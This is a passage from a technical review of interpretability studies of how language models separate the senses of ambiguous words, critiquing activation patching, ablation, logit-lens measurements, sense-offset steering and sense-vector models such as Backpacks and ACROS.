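The result also depends on the position at which the researcher reads the output. At "bank", the model computes the logits directly from the last activation at that position. At a later word, such as "holds", the swapped activation can affect the logits only if attention in a later layer moves information from "bank" to that word.

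### Distances and predictions in three models

Scott and colleagues are the only researchers discussed here who patched activations at homonyms. They began with 190 candidate pairs of sentences for homonyms and 97 for "concept-drift polysemes", words such as "mouse" that have gained a newer, related meaning. They kept a pair for a given model only if the next-token predictions in the two sentences differed enough. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence had to exceed 0.5 for the layer-by-layer measurements and 1.0 for the swaps. For the swaps, the two sentences also had to share fewer than 40% of their top predicted tokens. This left the following numbers of pairs:

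| Model | Layers | Homonyms, measured | Polysemes, measured | Homonyms, swapped | Polysemes, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 167 | 93 | 66 | 25 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 166 | 94 | 74 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 156 | 86 | 86 | 36 |

At every layer, they computed three measures for the ambiguous word. Activation distance is the cosine distance between its two activations. Logit distance is the cosine distance between the two lists of logits that W_U produces from them, and the third measure is the KL divergence between the resulting probabilities. The homonyms gave these values:

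| | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, activation distance | 0.069 | 0.215 | 0.167 |
| GPT-2 Small, KL divergence | 2.08 | 10.70 | 16.45 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, activation distance | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, logit distance | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, rank of KL divergence | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, activation distance | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
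| Qwen2.5-32B, rank of KL divergence | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.89 |

The GPT-2 values are means and the others are medians. In the two larger models, some divergences in the last layers were infinite, so the researchers ranked them on a scale from 0 to 1. The ranks show that divergence grows with depth but not by how much. Results for polysemes were similar, with activation distances of 0.064, 0.188 and 0.153 in GPT-2.

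Scott and colleagues conclude that the two meanings become most distinct in the middle layers and then move partly back together, while the predictions keep moving apart. They suggest this explains a puzzling result in *Lost in Disambiguation* (Capone, Auriemma and colleagues, 2024). When instruction-tuned models rated how similar two uses of a word were, their ratings agreed moderately with people's but did not correlate with the cosine similarity of the word's vectors.

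The word-order control supports the first part of this conclusion. In Llama, the activations for homonyms were further apart than those for reordered words at every layer, with medians of 0.483 against 0.113 in the early layers and 0.482 against 0.190 in the late ones. But Scott and colleagues ran the control only for activation distance, so there is no baseline for the growth in divergence. The lens's predictions usually become more specific towards the end of a model, so the divergence might grow for any two contexts that lead to different next words.

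The late decline also calls for caution. The researchers chose the boundaries between early, middle and late layers after looking at the curves, which makes a rise and fall easier to find. They did not correct the distances for anisotropy, which could account for some of the decline in GPT-2. In Qwen, the distance rises steeply again in the last layer.

### How missing normalisation would inflate the divergence

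The paper describes decoding as multiplication by W_U and does not mention the final normalisation. Omitting the normalisation would have little effect on logit distance, because cosine similarity ignores length, but it would greatly change the KL divergence.

Suppose a vocabulary has only two tokens, "money" and "mud". The normalised activation from one sentence gives them logits of 2 and 0, and the one from another sentence gives them 0 and 2. The probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12, swapped between the sentences, and the KL divergence between the two distributions is about 1.5. If the raw activations are ten times as long as the normalised ones, the logits are 20 and 0 and the divergence is about 20, even though the angle between the activations is the same.

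Activations tend to get longer with depth. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) notes that activations in GPT-2 XL's early layers are significantly shorter than those around layer 20. Without normalisation, the divergence between two sentences would therefore grow from layer to layer even if their activations' directions stayed the same.

The published values suggest that this may have happened. If the mean of 16.45 for GPT-2's late layers is in natural-log units, the tokens that the model expects in one sentence typically have a probability of about one in 14 million in the other. That is hard to believe for the word after "bank", where "and" or a full stop is a reasonable guess in either sense. Scott and colleagues attribute the infinite values in the larger models to almost certain predictions, which unnormalised logits would produce. If so, the contrast between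 converging activations and diverging predictions comes partly from comparing a measure that ignores length with one that depends on it. Repeating the measurement with the normalisation would settle the matter.

### What swapping the whole activation shows

In the patching experiment, Scott and colleagues swapped the activation at the ambiguous word in both directions. They then counted how many of the top ten predicted tokens matched those of the sentence that the activation came from. For homonyms, the average shares were:

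| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.34 | 0.77–0.79 | 0.96–0.97 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.28–0.34 | 0.73–0.78 | 0.95–0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.23–0.24 | 0.66–0.69 | 0.95 |

They also computed swap effectiveness, which is the KL divergence of the new predictions from the sentence's original ones, divided by the KL divergence of the new predictions from the source's. In GPT-2, its median rose from 0.11–0.14 in the early layers to 22–25 in the middle layers and 820–1,033 in the late layers. They take this as causal evidence that late activations determine the output even though those activations lie closer together.

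The late-layer result is weak evidence about senses, because the architecture guarantees most of it. After the last layer, only the normalisation and W_U remain, and neither uses any other position. Swapping the whole last-layer activation at the measured position must therefore reproduce the source's predictions exactly, for any two words in any two sentences, even "bank" and "violin". Swap effectiveness is then infinite, because the new predictions don't differ from the source's. A layer or two earlier, the original sentence can affect the predictions only through the remaining layers' attention, so the overlap will usually be high there too.

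The paper states that the swap took place at the ambiguous word, but it doesn't state where the researchers read the output. The results make it fairly clear that they read it at the same word. If they had read it at the end of the sentence, a last-layer swap at "bank" would have changed nothing, since no attention layers remain to carry the change to later words. The overlap would then have returned to its unpatched level, below 0.4 for every pair they kept, but instead it rose to 0.97.

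However, they may have checked the sentences at a different position. A model makes identical predictions at "pen" in "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs", so the KL divergence there is zero. Yet the pair passed the 0.5 threshold for all three models in the layer-by-layer set. The researchers probably ran the check at the end of the sentence. If so, passing it doesn't guarantee that the model could tell the senses apart at the word where they took their measurements. Most of the listed swap pairs avoid this problem because their text differs before the ambiguous word. One exception is "Please follow me to the conference room" and "Please follow my account on Twitter".

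In the middle layers of GPT-2, layers 4 to 8, the activation at the word already determines nearly 80% of the top ten predictions, but much of what it carries could be grammar. In most of the homonym pairs kept for GPT-2, the two uses are different parts of speech, as in "Yes I can help you now" and "The metal can holds tomato soup". A plain verb form such as "help" is likely after the first "can", and a form such as "holds" or "is" after the second. Swapping the activations would therefore change the predictions even if they carried no information about the word's meaning. "The steep bank holds the water" and "The local bank holds my money" make a better pair, since both uses are nouns after an adjective. Even there, the predictions may differ because of "steep" and "local" rather than the meaning of "bank".

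A useful control would be pairs with the same sense but different predictions, such as "The central bank" and "The local bank". If the overlap rose just as quickly for these, the curve would show when the next-token prediction settles, regardless of sense. Homonyms and polysemes gave nearly the same curves in all three models, which may support this reading, although Scott and colleagues interpret the similarity as a general mechanism for resolving ambiguity.

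### Setting a layer to zero

Scott and colleagues also ablated one layer at a time by setting its residual-stream activations to zero, then measured how much each difference between the two sentences shrank in later layers. In GPT-2, ablating an early layer removed nearly all of the activation distance, and ablating a late one removed about 10%. Qwen was similar, with losses near 100% until about layer 30 and about 5% in the late layers. In Llama, by contrast, activation distance fell by only 8% after an early ablation, 14% after a middle one and 4% after a late one, but KL divergence fell by 95–100% whichever layer was ablated. Protecting the first two, three or four layers from ablation changed the results only slightly.

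The paper doesn't specify which positions were set to zero, so these figures are hard to interpret. Zeroing every position would give the later layers the same input for both sentences, and all differences would vanish at any depth. The results for Llama rule that out. If only the ambiguous word was zeroed, attention could copy "steep" or "local" to its position again in the next layer. This fits the small losses but makes the total losses in GPT-2 and Qwen puzzling.

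A vector of zeros is also unlike any activation the model normally produces, so the collapse of Llama's predictions may reflect general damage. Sun and colleagues found that setting massive activations to zero can ruin a model, even though setting them to their averages changes almost nothing.

Scott and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only base decoders, used raw cosine distances and the plain logit lens, and can't separate the effect of a model's size from that of its design. They also note that neither cosine distance nor patching shows whether a linear classifier could read the sense from a given layer. Nobody seems to have published a reply to the paper yet.

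### Adding or removing only the sense offset

A sharper test would change only the part of the activation that differs between the senses. To turn a financial "bank" into a river one, add the difference between the centroids at that layer:

h′ = h + (μ_river − μ_financial)

For a word with two senses, this is twice the river offset. To remove the sense altogether, let u be the offset scaled to length 1 and m the word mean, and compute:

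h′ = h − ((h − m) · u) · u

The activation then has the same value along the sense direction as the word mean, and its components in all perpendicular directions stay the same. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) applies both kinds of intervention to the direction that distinguishes which language a model writes in.

The effect of an added offset should be measured at a word after "bank". Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so an offset added at "bank" after layer 6 is still there after the last layer and contributes directly to the logits at "bank". The logit lens computes this same contribution, so measuring the effect at "bank" would partly repeat the readout. The offset can affect a later word only through attention.

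For example, one could add the offset at "bank" in a middle layer as the model processes "They photographed the bank because it was", which fits both senses. If the model uses the offset, words such as "muddy" and "eroded" should become more likely after "was", and "closed" and "bankrupt" less likely. A simple score would be the average log probability of river words minus that of financial words, with both lists chosen in advance.

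Removing the offset is a weaker test. In "They photographed the savings bank because it was", the model can attend to "savings" when it reaches "was", even if nothing at "bank" distinguishes the senses any more. A small effect would therefore not show that the model ignores the offset in ordinary use.

The result means little without vectors for comparison, all scaled to the length of the real offset:

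- *Random vectors.* These show how much any change of this size disturbs the model. *Steering the Language Axis* includes this control. As with the decoded lists, it is easy to beat.
- *Offsets from shuffled labels.* Unlike random vectors, these point in directions along which activations at "bank" really vary. Scaling is essential here, because shuffled offsets are shorter than a real one and would otherwise have less effect for that reason alone.
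- *The offset at a neutral word.* Replace "bank" with "place" in all the sentences, and compute the difference between the two sets at "place". If adding this difference at "bank" works equally well, the effect comes from the topic of the sentences.

No published study seems to have run this test on the senses of a homonym. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) has the closest design. It gives the model a word to rate and a reply that begins "I find {word} to be more". It then adds a semantic axis, whose two ends are antonyms, at the positions of that word only. It does this in a single layer, 30% of the way through a model with 3 billion parameters and halfway through one with 70 billion. The study measures the next token after "more", so the axis can affect that token only indirectly. It also scales each addition to the length of the activation, so that every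 axis is applied with equal strength.

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* took a vector for anger minus calm from the embeddings of GPT-2 XL and added it at layer 20, which had at most a very small effect. A vector taken just before layer 2 had a much larger effect, though still less than the usual vector. The early vectors may have been weaker partly because they are shorter. This suggests computing a sense offset at the layer where it will be added.

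*AutoLexSteer* (2026) steers a model towards the word "bank" by averaging the differences between "bank" and five other words, such as "treasury", "lender" and "brokerage". The difference vectors have cosine similarities of only about 0.3–0.4, so the choice of starting word matters. Their average also includes the change from one word to another, which a sense offset excludes by design, so the average could make "bank" more likely without distinguishing its two senses.

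A direction can also separate two groups very well but still control the model poorly. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using prompts with conflicting instructions. The direction that separated the activations best was based on the difference between group averages, much like a sense offset. Adding it raised the target score only from 0.132 to 0.156, and the model began to refuse requests and repeat itself. Another direction at the same layer, the average of four classifiers each trained on one kind of conflict, raised the score to 0.530.

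A sense offset might fail in the same way, because the model may use only some of the differences that the offset contains. If adding the offset had no effect, other directions that separate the senses would be worth testing before concluding that the model doesn't use the distinction between them. An effect would be easier to interpret, provided the controls didn't produce it too.

Researchers can also intervene on the text instead of the activations. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019) took 25,096 pairs of SemCor sentences that use the same word in different senses and joined the two sentences in each pair with "and". It then compared the word's similarity to the centroid of its own sense with its similarity to the centroid of the other sense. This tests what moves a word's vector, but not what the model does with the vector afterwards.

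### Attention heads that find the disambiguating word

The separation between senses must begin with attention, because only attention can carry information from "savings" to the position of "bank". In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) looked for the attention heads responsible in Pythia, a family of decoder models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters.

Rivière and Trott used 504 sentence pairs such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". People had rated how related the two meanings were on a scale from 1 to 5. Rivière and Trott left out the dataset's verb sentences because the disambiguating words come after the verb, so a decoder can't use them when it processes the verb. At each layer, they measured how much of the variation in the ratings the cosine distances explained. At the best layer, the distances explained 15% in the smallest model,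 52% in the 410-million-parameter model and 60% in the best model, which has 6.9 billion parameters. The corresponding figure for agreement between people was 64%.

Next they measured how much each head attends to "marinated" or "friendly" from the position of "lamb". In the smallest model, one head in layer 3 gave the disambiguating word 76% of its attention on average. This attention grew during training at about the same time as the distances began to match the ratings, around steps 1,000 to 2,000 of 143,000.

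This head might attend to the previous word, whatever it is. In these sentences the disambiguating word always comes directly before the noun, so such a head would look the same as one that picks out the disambiguating word. To tell them apart, Rivière and Trott subtracted each head's usual attention to the previous word. They also inserted "kind of" before the noun and wrote versions in which a verb disambiguates the noun ("He polished the case", "He filed the case"). The heads in the smallest model performed poorly with such changes, but several heads in the 410-million-parameter model still attended to the disambiguating word.

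Ablating the selected heads made disambiguation worse, particularly in the smallest model. Disambiguation here means how well distances match human ratings, so this is causal evidence that the heads help produce the geometry that separates the senses, but it doesn't show that the model's predictions depend on that geometry. One could study both questions together by ablating the same heads and measuring the model's next-word predictions after "lamb".

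### Models with explicit sense vectors

In an ordinary transformer, the effect of a change at layer 6 depends on everything the later layers do with it. The Backpack models of Hewitt and colleagues remove this uncertainty, because their sense vectors go straight into the weighted sum that the output matrix W turns into logits. If a vector v has the weight α and a researcher multiplies its contribution by b, the logits change by exactly

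(b − 1) · α · W · v

The readout W · v therefore also gives the effect of an intervention.

The drawback is that a model has to be trained as a Backpack from the start. Cruz and Aji (2026), in *Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces*, tried to convert SmolLM2-360M, a small ordinary decoder, into a Backpack. Its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose from 25.1 to between 196 and 357, even in a version that kept the original layers fixed. They think that a mixture of a few vectors can't carry all the information the model needs for prediction. In 10,000 of the model's final activations, 32 directions accounted for 84.9% of the variance, and 287 were needed to reach 95%. They add that this doesn't prove their explanation, since a Backpack's vectors vary with the input.

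Their own method, ACROS, leaves the original model unchanged and adds sense vectors alongside it:

h_new = h + g · M

Here h is the model's final activation, M is a weighted sum of sense vectors for the tokens so far, and g is a single learned number. Because g starts at 0, the model initially behaves exactly as it did without the added parts. Training on 10.5 billion tokens adjusts only those parts, and the final perplexity is 25.09.

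To test whether ACROS distinguishes word senses, Cruz and Aji compared the strengths of a word's sense vectors in a sentence with their strengths in prompts such as "bank: a financial institution", one for each WordNet definition. They chose the definition with the highest cosine similarity for each of 7,253 words in a standard test set:

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| BEM, trained on labelled senses | 79.0 |
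| Always the first sense in WordNet | 65.2 |
| ACROS | 64.95 |
| The original model's activations, compared in the same way | 63.75 |
| The definition to which the original model gives the highest probability | 56.24 |

ACROS gets this score without any training on labelled senses, and versions for two other small decoders score within half a point of it. But the original activations score almost as well, so they already contained nearly all of the information. Always choosing the first sense, which is usually the most common one, scores slightly better than ACROS.

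Cruz and Aji tested steering on 5,161 cases in which people had suggested substitutes for a word in context, such as "story" or "piece" for "article". They prompted the model for a suitable substitute and strengthened one of the word's sense vectors by 20%. When they used the human answers to choose the best vector, the log probability of those answers rose in every case, by 0.0016 on average, which is a relative increase of 0.16% in probability.

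The perfect success rate is weak evidence, because a randomly chosen vector raised the probability of the human answers 50.6% of the time. If each vector has an even chance of working, at least one of ten independent vectors will work in 99.9% of cases. When the researchers chose the vector from the model's own top predictions, 89.8% of cases succeeded, which is better evidence. But this could also happen without any knowledge of senses, because the model's top predictions probably include many of the words that people suggested.

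ACROS adds its vectors after the last layer, so SmolLM2's own layers never process them. The experiment therefore shows how the new vectors affect the logits, but not whether the original model's middle layers use the difference between two senses.

At equal effect, changing the best single coordinate of the final activation is, if anything, slightly more precise than ACROS, although Cruz and Aji argue that their vectors allow more precise steering than the original activations do. When they changed that coordinate, the effect was 6.2 times as large as with ACROS, but the predictions as a whole changed 31 times as much, measured by KL divergence. However, the two changes differ in strength, and with shifts this small the effect grows in proportion to the strength while the divergence grows with its square. Weakening the single-coordinate change until its effect matched that of ACROS would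 therefore divide its divergence by about 39, from 0.0000177 to roughly 0.00000046, compared with 0.00000057 for ACROS.
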